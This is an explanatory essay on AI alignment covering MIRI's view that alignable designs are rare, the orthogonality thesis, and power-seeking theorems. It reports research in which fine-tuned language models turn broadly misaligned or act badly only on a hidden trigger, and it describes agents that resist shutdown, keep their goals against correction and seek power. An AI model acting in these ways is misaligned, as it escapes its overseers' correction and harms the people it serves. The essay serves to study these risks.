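# Whether Some AI Architectures Can Be Aligned and Understood

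## The claim that alignable designs are a small part of what could be built

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studies how to align systems that would surpass people at reasoning, planning and science. In *Why AI Safety?*, an introduction to MIRI's work, its executive director Nate Soares described the possible designs for such systems as extremely varied. In his view, people could align only a small fraction of these designs, and fewer still are in fact aligned. He thought an additional alignment researcher could do the most good by helping to ensure that the first generally intelligent systems are alignable.

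Soares offered the picture "loosely speaking" and did not estimate the size of the target. He gave four reasons to worry about advanced AI. People will probably fail to give an advanced system objectives that exactly match their own. The mismatch will then probably give the system incentives that conflict catastrophically with what people want. AI systems can become intelligent enough to win such a conflict. Nobody can predict well when such systems will arrive (15 years or 150, in his example), and progress may speed up near the end, leaving little time to change research direction. All four could be true even if every design were about equally hard to align, so the claim that the target is small needs a further argument. MIRI's argument was about understanding. It expected developers to miss the alignable region unless they had a fairly principled grasp of how their systems reason and how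 that reasoning connects to the intended objective.

Soares put the implication more bluntly in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016), where he described MIRI as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". He admitted in a note that he had not yet argued for the view that developers need a good model of how a system does its cognitive work.

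### How developers make present-day systems

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Its units sit in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights or more, and no programmer writes them by hand.

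Gradient descent sets the weights. Developers choose a loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For every weight $w$ the training program works out how much the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times on new examples. Developers therefore choose the structure, the data and the loss, while the procedure finds the weights. They then have to work out, if they can, how the finished network turns inputs into outputs. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on training data and alignment, reviews how patterns in the data shape the structure that forms inside a network, and how that structure affects behaviour on new inputs. It argues that most modern alignment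 techniques work by changing the training data, and so change the internal structure only indirectly.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To generate text, a program runs the model repeatedly, adding one piece each time and feeding the longer text back in. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Many such models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought.

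Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which developers score what the system does rather than showing it the right output. The training program then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who compare replies, or from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. Two networks that behave identically in training earn identical scores, even if they would behave quite differently elsewhere.

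An agent is a system that picks actions over many steps to bring about some outcome, observing the results as it goes and using them to pick the next action. A chess program is a simple agent. A language model becomes an agent when another program lets it run commands on a computer and returns each result to it as text.

### Alignable and aligned

A design here means the combination of an AI system's architecture (its fixed structure, such as layers, memory and loops), its training method and the program around it. The architecture alone determines fairly little about what the system does, since the same layers can be used in a text predictor that does nothing until somebody types or in an agent with access to a bank account.

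A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. A design is alignable if developers could align it with the knowledge, time and money they can realistically have. For example, a car that pulls to the left has its wheels out of line. If the suspension has adjusting bolts, a mechanic can set the wheels straight in an hour, so the car is alignable, but it isn't aligned until someone does the work. If the maker instead welded the suspension at the wrong angle, a workshop could cut the front end apart and rebuild it, but hardly any owner would pay for that or wait for it, so for the owner's purposes the car is not alignable.

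MIRI (2016) likewise described aligning an AI system as a separate task from building one. In another note to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, Soares wrote that getting into the alignable region is not necessarily harder or more important than getting from there to a system that is aligned enough. He expected the wider research community to be better suited to the second step.

A design is understandable if people can correctly say what problem each part of the system solves and why the whole behaves as it does. It is tractable if developers can find it and afford it before less safe designs reach the same capability. An understandable system may still be misaligned, but engineers could then see that it pursues the wrong goal.

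### How deep the understanding has to go

The shallowest kind of understanding is being able to predict a system's behaviour, which testers do by running it on many inputs and extrapolating from the results. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a computer-security professional and a philanthropist, uses a calculation to show a limit of this method. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, roughly $10^{2400}$. If $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave, that is only one in $10^{2300}$, and random testing at a billion inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might find one anyway. According to the dialogue, the danger comes from any process that selects for unusual states, and a human attacker is only the familiar example. A clean test record is therefore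 good evidence about inputs that resemble the tests, but much weaker evidence about inputs that such a process has selected.

There is still a serious case for working at the level of behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described it in *Effability principle* (2017) as the rival to his own position and called it the Supervisability Principle. According to this principle, behaviour is the only thing about an AI that developers can compare directly with something already aligned, namely human behaviour, so they should seek the greatest possible accuracy there rather than in small internal pieces that they have no comparable way to check.

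Reading a language model's chain of thought gives a somewhat deeper view, because a person or a second program can follow the written steps and may notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. But the network also generates the chain of thought, one token at a time, and reading the text does not reveal the calculations that produced each token.

The deepest kind of understanding is an account of the computation itself, which could add to what testing shows. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, want to use facts about the algorithm a network has learned to estimate how often it would do something rare and unacceptable, even if no example has turned up in a sample.

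Yudkowsky's own illustration of insight at this depth is expected utility, the textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent that follows it rates each action $a$ by

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the action and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. The formula separates beliefs from preferences. An agent that reaches for some cheese and finds it too high can revise $P$ and leave $U$ alone. Someone who lacked this distinction might suppose that all of an AI's goals have to be open to change for it to cope with a changing world, and might never think of building one with a fixed, known preference. Yudkowsky worried that other ideas of this kind are still missing, and that without them alignment may be far harder or even impossible. He granted that a developer with no idea where a large reinforcement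 learner keeps its preferences could in principle succeed through extreme caution and monitoring. He did not recommend trying.

Nearly everyone agrees that more understanding helps. *Understandability principle*, a companion entry, concedes that the idea in its broadest form applies so widely that it risks being a mere applause line. People disagree about how deeply developers must understand a system before they can safely rely on it.

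### What MIRI asked for in 2017

MIRI (2017) gave a demanding answer in its December fundraising post, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future to what would have to come first. Humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wants, and before that, an end to the years of acute danger. Ending them would take some new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad problem-solving ability, work on a small set of science and engineering tasks. The AGI would have to be aligned and have no more capabilities than those tasks require. If anyone managed to build it, MIRI expected two factors to be responsible: a careful project with a large enough lead to spend time on safety (step 7a), and "a strong white-boxed system understanding" (step 7b), which means understanding how the system works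 internally rather than treating it as a black box.

Rob Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the steps on the list describe what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a plan to build AGI. It describes MIRI's own part as becoming less confused about which designs are easier to align.

Step 7b requires developers to understand in depth how their system breaks cognitive problems down and solves them, including which problems each part works on and how the parts interact. They should be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that the system is aligned and effective. They should also modify the system only in ways that keep it possible to explain it like this. High test scores or a readable chain of thought would not meet this standard.

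MIRI's argument draws on secure software, and the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* illustrates it with passwords. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because a flaw that exposes two of them will probably expose the rest. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can be used to check a login but can't feasibly be turned back into the password. Safety then no longer depends on keeping the file secret. The dialogue calls the reasoning behind such a system its safety-story and recommends resting it on as few assumptions as possible. For the same reason, it says developers should build an AI to suspend itself after a set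 amount of self-improvement until a programmer has checked what changed, rather than guess how fast it could improve.

Step 8 follows from 7b. If developers need this sort of account, leading researchers have to steer early towards designs that allow one, because MIRI did not expect most approaches to be "alignable after the fact without long, multi-year delays". In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with a funder, Yudkowsky had already said he had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AGI project at the last moment with results to make its AI safe.

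The fundraising post gives no argument for the length of the delay. The nearest thing to one is in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to the password dialogue. Its security professional insists that nobody can add robustness to finished software, because every part exposed to an attacker is a liability, along with everything that part interacts with. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, does far less than Ubuntu, a popular general-purpose one, because its developers cannot review that much code to their standard. Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) estimates the delay by comparing a reckless project with a hurried but careful one that has the same ideas, similar computing power and a better than 25% chance of success. The careful project will normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the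 reckless project takes two years, the careful one will normally take at least three; if it takes ten, at least twelve. The extra time goes into things like building monitoring tools, developing a separate AI to inspect the first, and waiting for people to approve major steps.

These numbers rest on analogies to space probes, nuclear plants and NASA code that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line, and Yudkowsky presented them as a reasonable working premise. The 50% is the extra time needed to be careful from the start, whereas step 8 concerns a team that has already built the wrong kind of system and wants to repair it. If the comparison with operating systems holds, that team would almost have to start again, but the delay could be much shorter if trained networks turn out to be easier to correct than finished software.

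### Four questions inside the claim

The claim that alignable designs are rare combines separate questions: how common these designs are, whether developers can find them, and whether developers can recognize them. Even if nearly all capable designs were misaligned, it would hardly matter if developers had an inexpensive and reliable way to produce the others. Developers could also be in serious trouble when half of all capable designs are aligned, if they can't tell which ones are.

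1. What share of capable designs would be misaligned? A share only means something relative to a way of drawing from the space. Counting every possible program may give a very different answer from counting the systems that gradient descent tends to produce, and developers do not pick at random in either case.

2. Does a class of designs exist that is both alignable and understandable? MIRI went looking for one itself: Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described a search for new foundations to replace gradient descent. Others doubt that developers need a special class, a view that *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) records as the position that AGI may come soon from systems like current ones, so researchers should improve the alignment of those.

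3. Could such a class match other designs at a bearable cost? The professional in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* argues that some cost will always remain, since anyone with the same tools can turn a fast careful method into a faster careless one. How large it would be for AI is a separate matter.

4. Would developers choose it? In the same dialogue an investor describes the head of a drone company who puts off thinking about security and rejects anything that might slow him down, because a competitor could reach the market first. A safe design that worked perfectly well would be of no use to his customers if he never adopted it.

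## Whether intelligence leaves an AI's goals open

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If the thesis is right, developers can't rely on intelligence alone to make a system behave well, so they have a reason to look for designs that can be aligned.

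A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and left out any ability to judge which ends are worth having. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, since the man could still be excellent at arranging his week to get what he prefers.

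Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Three claims under one name

Bostrom wrote in a footnote that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, including one that respects people.

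Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, calls this the weak form and adds a strong form about difficulty. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as those people, and its mind would not have to be twisted or inefficient. Some goals are hopeless for anyone, but that difficulty lies in the goal. The strong form describes the thinking an agent has to do once it exists, so engineers might still find some goals much harder than others to put into a machine.

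The third claim is about likelihood, and readers often take it to be what the thesis means. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the possibility of unfriendly AI and then talking as if they had shown that it is probable, or even that intelligence is no guide at all to motivation. Its author ran two informal polls. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the essay admits that the wording may have confused people, but the misreading is easy to make because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

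The three claims support different arguments about AI:

| Claim | What it asserts | Argument that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal | Developers cannot count on a capable system to become good by itself |
| Equal difficulty | A system need not think any worse for having a particular goal | Misaligned systems will not fall behind merely because their goals are bad |
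| Likelihood | The systems that developers build will often have goals nobody intended | Most capable designs would be misaligned |

The equal-difficulty claim, if true, also helps the search for alignable designs. Having good goals would not make a system less intelligent, so any alignment tax would have to come from elsewhere, such as the work of giving the system those goals and checking that it has them.

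An essay MIRI published on why advanced AI would be lethal by default uses only the thesis's possibility claim, concluding that AIs are "not automatically nice". It lists the technical difficulty of aiming a system at the right goals as a separate premise, along with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals share many intermediate steps.

### A planner with a slot for the goal

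The simplest argument that an intelligent AI could have any goal relies on the expected-utility rule, which separates beliefs from preferences. A programmer can therefore write the search for a good action once and plug in any goal afterwards.

For example, a program might control a greenhouse with 100 seedlings on a frosty night and have three possible actions. It estimates how many seedlings would survive each action, turns each estimate into a score, and carries out the action with the highest score. An owner who wants the seedlings to live uses the number of survivors as the score, while an owner who wants them dead puts a minus sign in front of that number.

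| Action | Estimated survivors | Score when the goal is to save them | Score when the goal is to kill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vents | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Shut the vents | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Shut the vents and run the heater | 90 | 90 | −90 |

The saving program runs the heater and the killing program opens the vents, although their code differs only in the line with the minus sign.

Now suppose the heater leaks fumes that would kill all but 10 of the seedlings, and engineers improve each program's predictions so that it detects the leak. The saving program shuts the vents and leaves the heater off, so 50 seedlings survive instead of the 10 its old plan would have left. The killing program switches to the heater, so 10 survive instead of 20. Better prediction has made each program more effective at its own task without moving its goal any closer to the other's.

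AIXI is the idealised case of such a planner. It is a mathematical agent, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, with no limit on its computing power. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the plan with the highest weighted reward. In simplified form, the value of a plan $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,R_q(\pi)$$

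where $q$ runs over the programs that fit the observations, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $R_q(\pi)$ is the total reward the agent would receive under $\pi$ if $q$ were the true description of the world. The reward can track anything measurable, whether paperclips or human health, and the formula stays the same.

AIXI's goal can't be changed quite as freely as the greenhouse program's, however. Yudkowsky points out that the goals of AIXI-tl, a version with limits on time and program length, can only be direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to pursue the creation of large, real diamonds. He treats orthogonality as a claim about the whole space of designs, and a particular architecture may well suit some goals better than others.

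### From the ideal planner to a machine someone could build

No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), tried to extend the argument to real machines. He narrowed the thesis to exclude goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent (his example takes five planets' worth of material to write down). He then imagined an AIXI-like agent with some goal $G$, tasked with designing an AI that could exist in our universe and would pursue $G$. If the designer could succeed, such an AI is possible, even though the designer is not.

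This leaves open whether the designer would succeed. Armstrong argues that the designer would, mainly because the alternative is hard to believe. Someone who disagrees must believe that, for some goal, a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would still fail to build an efficient system that pursued that goal. He accepted that his arguments do not prove the thesis for AIs people could build, but he thought they made it more likely.

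He also admitted that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no separate utility function that an engineer could swap. He proposed workarounds for these cases. People have an enormous range of goals, and developers could presumably build an AI with any goal some person has had. They could also join two programs, one of which measures progress towards $G$ and punishes or erases the other when progress stalls. The second program needs only to be intelligent and have survival as a goal.

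His best argument about superintelligence uses an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. A human-level AI with goal $G$ could ask the oracle about each action it is considering and take whichever serves $G$ best. The pair would then act as a superintelligence with goal $G$. Anyone who thinks all superintelligent systems must share the same few goals therefore has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why nobody could use one this way. One weakness is that the human-level AI has to think of the plans it asks about, so the pair might be less capable than a single system that invented its own. But any capable planner must be able to predict consequences, and it would be strange if that skill worked only for agents with those few goals.

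### Whether moral knowledge would change the goal

If there are objective moral facts, as moral realists hold, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them. Bostrom gave several reasons why it might not. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, learning moral facts would not change the system's goals. Bostrom's other reasons do not depend on Hume's view. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override a motivating moral belief, or it might be superb at planning but lack some other faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

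These replies assume that a system can be highly intelligent without the missing faculty. *The domain of orthogonality* disagrees with Bostrom on this point, arguing that moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them would rule out many combinations of goals and intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that if a paperclip maximizer must be a defective mind, the defect should show up somewhere as worse prediction or planning, and that calling the system "unintelligent" does not reduce what it can build.

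Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argued that the objection requires moral facts to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them to feel compelled to act on them. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubted it but did not rule it out. He also conceded that part of his own case was circular, because it assumed that stable final goals are possible, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

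Even if all of it were true, people might not be safe. Suppose the correct morality demands as much pleasure as possible and gives humans no special status. A superintelligence that obeyed it might break people down and turn their matter into something that could feel more pleasure. Häggström also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by Armstrong, in which a system's goals drift over time and settle at one of several end points. Developers would then have to start the system with goals close enough to a good end point.

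### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object, on different grounds, that the usual case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities and more, while the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system that exceeds people in general intelligence should be able to do so too.

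Müller and Cannon question whether instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough on its own. A chess program, they argue, is not dangerous while it considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it has to consider its wider situation and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. They ask why a program capable of that would not also come to think that some things matter more than winning.

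Häggström answers that a system can consider a thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence would not make anyone more inclined to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If a Go-playing system ranks outcomes only by games won, then "killing all humans has negative utility" is false on its scale, and a smarter system will recognize this more clearly. A similar obstacle arises when a system reflects on the goal itself, because it judges any change by the goal it already has. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he can foresee the murders and does not want them now. The greenhouse program that kills seedlings would likewise refuse an offer to delete its minus sign, because it would estimate that more seedlings would survive after the change.

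A system can still have reason to change its goal. Häggström describes a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger AI. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer accepts because doing so will result in more paperclips.

Häggström's reply works for a system that has a fixed ranking of outcomes and uses it for every decision, but it is less convincing for systems without such a ranking. He suggests that people change their goals so readily because they lack clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained network might lack that insight too. The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence and think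 a highly capable system of that kind could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Systems that learn goals and abilities together

In the greenhouse program, a person typed the goal on one line. Training by gradient descent has no such line, since it adjusts the weights behind a network's predictions and the weights behind its choices in the same process. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary, notes how much depends on Bostrom's supposition that someone "could" program a superintelligence with stable and overwhelming final goals. If training cannot produce some combination of goal and ability, it matters little in practice that the combination is logically possible.

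A commenter in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* objected to arguing from the size of the space of minds. There are infinitely many integers, yet none has two different prime factorizations, and the commenter argued that some undiscovered theorem might similarly tie high intelligence to certain goals. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the space was the weakest of his six arguments. His reply seems fair because the plug-in planner argument does not depend on that size, though that argument gives little evidence about what training tends to produce.

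An AI's intelligence and its goals could be linked in several ways. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that a system might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. It also suggests that most systems will have human-compatible motives if these are about as easy to produce as any others, because nearly all developers want them.

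A link between intelligence and goals could also work against people. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers it a significant possibility, though not the most likely one, that only some goals stay stable when a powerful system reflects on itself and retrains. Human-friendly goals might not be among them, perhaps because such a system can only supervise its own retraining properly when the goal is a direct function of its sense data. None of this refutes the possibility claim, but it does make it risky to assume that every goal will be equally easy to train into a system. Experiments can begin to show how a system's conduct varies with its ability in practice.

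### What narrow training did to language models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen in training.

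Its behaviour also changed outside coding. Its answers to ordinary questions sometimes included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology or dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers chose these questions because they tended to elicit such answers, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often they would occur in everyday use.

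The controls help to show what caused it:

- Models that the team trained in much the same way on secure code did not show similar misalignment.
- Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.
- Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests did comply with such requests, but they did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly went on refusing.

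Betley and colleagues hypothesized from this that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters, as well as the examples' content.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. The team instructed a model to be evil and had it generate number sequences, which included numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. It gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word, so a test without the trigger could have missed the misbehaviour.

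The researchers also fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not received the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It often gave misaligned answers when they placed the questions inside a coding task, so the effect does not require that training.

All this supports a limited version of what we would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. A few thousand further examples can make a model behave quite differently from another with the same architecture and initial training. A model's good conduct before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

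The experiments do not show that traits vary independently of one another, and if anything they suggest the opposite, because training one narrow habit produced many others. Conduct also varied with ability. Misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker models, appeared in about 20% of cases with GPT-4o and rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1. These figures do not show whether the trend continued in the much stronger models OpenAI has since released. Researchers also cannot determine from the rate of misaligned answers alone whether a model kept all its skill. They have to test the same model's abilities before and after the training.

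Another gap is that Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, whereas Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that recommends a hitman in one answer and praises dictators in the next may not be pursuing any goal.

Later work suggests that a model's earlier training shapes which other traits it picks up along with the narrow habit. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varied across questions. They could partly predict how aligned an answer would be after fine-tuning from the model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it reads a question, even when they recorded these before fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example. The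 narrow habit and the broad misalignment may therefore be hard to separate with this kind of training, though testing one set of schedules can't show that no method would work.

### What the thesis leaves unsaid about frequency

Armstrong thought the relevance of the orthogonality thesis to developers was "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* goes further and claims that arguments about what is possible have almost no bearing on how likely misalignment is.

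Bostrom wrote that an AI whose only aim was to count grains of sand or make paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This matters a great deal if it is right, but it does not follow from orthogonality. Whether it is right depends on how developers put goals into systems, and simple goals may not be easier to put into a network that learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

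The existence argument applies equally to good and bad goals. It shows that someone could use the same steps to build either the greenhouse program that kills seedlings or the one that saves them, but it gives no reason to expect one more often than the other.

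## Whether most capable designs would have the wrong goals

Whether "most" capable designs are misaligned depends on how one weights them. Mathematicians call such a weighting a probability measure. It gives each set of designs a weight between 0 and 1, and the set of all designs has weight 1. When sets don't overlap, their combined weight is the sum of their individual weights.

We can't give every possible design equal weight, because there are infinitely many possible programs. If each had a chance of one in a trillion, any trillion and one of them would together have a chance above 1. If each had a chance of zero, the total would be zero instead of 1. Listing the programs and tracking the share that are aligned doesn't work either, because the share depends on the order of the list. If aligned and misaligned programs alternate, half of any long stretch is aligned. If the same programs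 are rearranged so that nine misaligned ones come before each aligned one, the share falls to a tenth. This order can continue forever because there are infinitely many programs of both kinds.

The measure that matters for safety comes from what developers choose and what their training methods do:

$$P(\text{misaligned}) = \sum_{d} P(d)\,P(\text{misaligned}\mid d)$$

Here $d$ runs over the designs capable enough to matter, $P(d)$ is the chance that developers build design $d$, and the last factor is the chance that it ends up with the wrong goals. Suppose there are ten such designs. Nine come out misaligned 99% of the time, and the tenth only 5% of the time. Developers would get a misaligned system about 90% of the time if they picked at random, but only 5% of the time if they all picked the tenth design. MIRI hoped to change $P(d)$, while researchers have mostly argued about the last factor.

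### Why a wrong goal might be dangerous

A system with the wrong goal could be harmless. If its only goal were to finish a crossword, it might finish and stop. Many researchers expect worse because some intermediate steps are useful for almost any final goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. The steps Bostrom listed are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that was given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computers to help find a proof.

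Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal from his claim that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the accounts philosophers have offered can support the frightening conclusions drawn from it.

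### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this question mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent in a world. Each model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues held the world fixed and asked which actions would be optimal under most reward functions.

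A robot with two doors shows the idea. The left door leads to state A, where the robot stays for good. The right door leads to a corridor from which it can go to B or to C and stay there. Give the three end states rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
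| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

If all six orders are equally likely (statisticians call such rewards exchangeable), the right door is best two thirds of the time. If the right door led to 99 end states and the left door to one, the right door would be best 99% of the time.

The right door also gives the robot more power, which Turner and colleagues define roughly as how well an agent could do on average across a range of reward functions. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect a reward of 1/2 at A. In the corridor, it can choose the larger of two such rewards, which averages 2/3.

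Their main theorem extends this to much larger worlds. It concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run. A long-run outcome is a record of how much of its time such an agent ends up spending in each state. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. The theorem has two conditions:

- Swapping certain states with one another turns $D'$ into a copy of itself inside $D$.
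- Any other outcome that could be strictly best under some reward function involves none of the states in $D$ or $D'$.

Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour $D$ as versions that favour $D'$. If $D$ also contains an outcome outside the copy that could be strictly best, then for some reward functions strictly more versions favour $D$.

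Shutdown fits this pattern when the model represents it as a state with no way out. It is one long-run outcome among many, so most shuffled rewards favour a different one. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches only the "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions for the game would therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble its real score. The same holds for any single resting place. Under most reward functions, a robot would not settle in the exact centre of a room, but it could pass through the centre and leave, which it can't do with shutdown.

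Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their setting differs from real AI systems. Their results cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. The theorem also describes where an agent ends up, but not always which actions take it there.

A more serious limit, to my reader's purpose of estimating frequencies, is that the theorem counts every shuffle equally.

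A developer who wanted the robot to go left might assign a reward of 10 to A and 0 to B and C. Two of the three ways to arrange those rewards favour the right door, but the developer did not choose either of them. The paper concedes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement of optimality. It called a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the robot picks the best end state only 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. It is far from optimal but still goes right in two thirds of cases, because each setting that sends it to A has counterparts that send it to B and to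 C. The result covers many more kinds of agent, but it is still a count of settings and doesn't show which ones training would produce.

Turner later warned against treating such results as forecasts. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward reinforces some of a network's computations over others during training, and that the trained network need not have reward as its goal. If he is right, a theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function may describe trained networks poorly.

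### What random desires would lead an agent to do

Gallow treats the question more generally by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Sia assigns a number to each way the whole world might go, based on how much she desires it. Gallow draws these numbers independently from distributions symmetric around the same average, and assumes that Sia maximizes expected utility. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either.

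With three or more acts, some become likelier choices than others. If the numbers come from identical bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, our uncertainty about the expected utility of act $A$ has the standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2}$$

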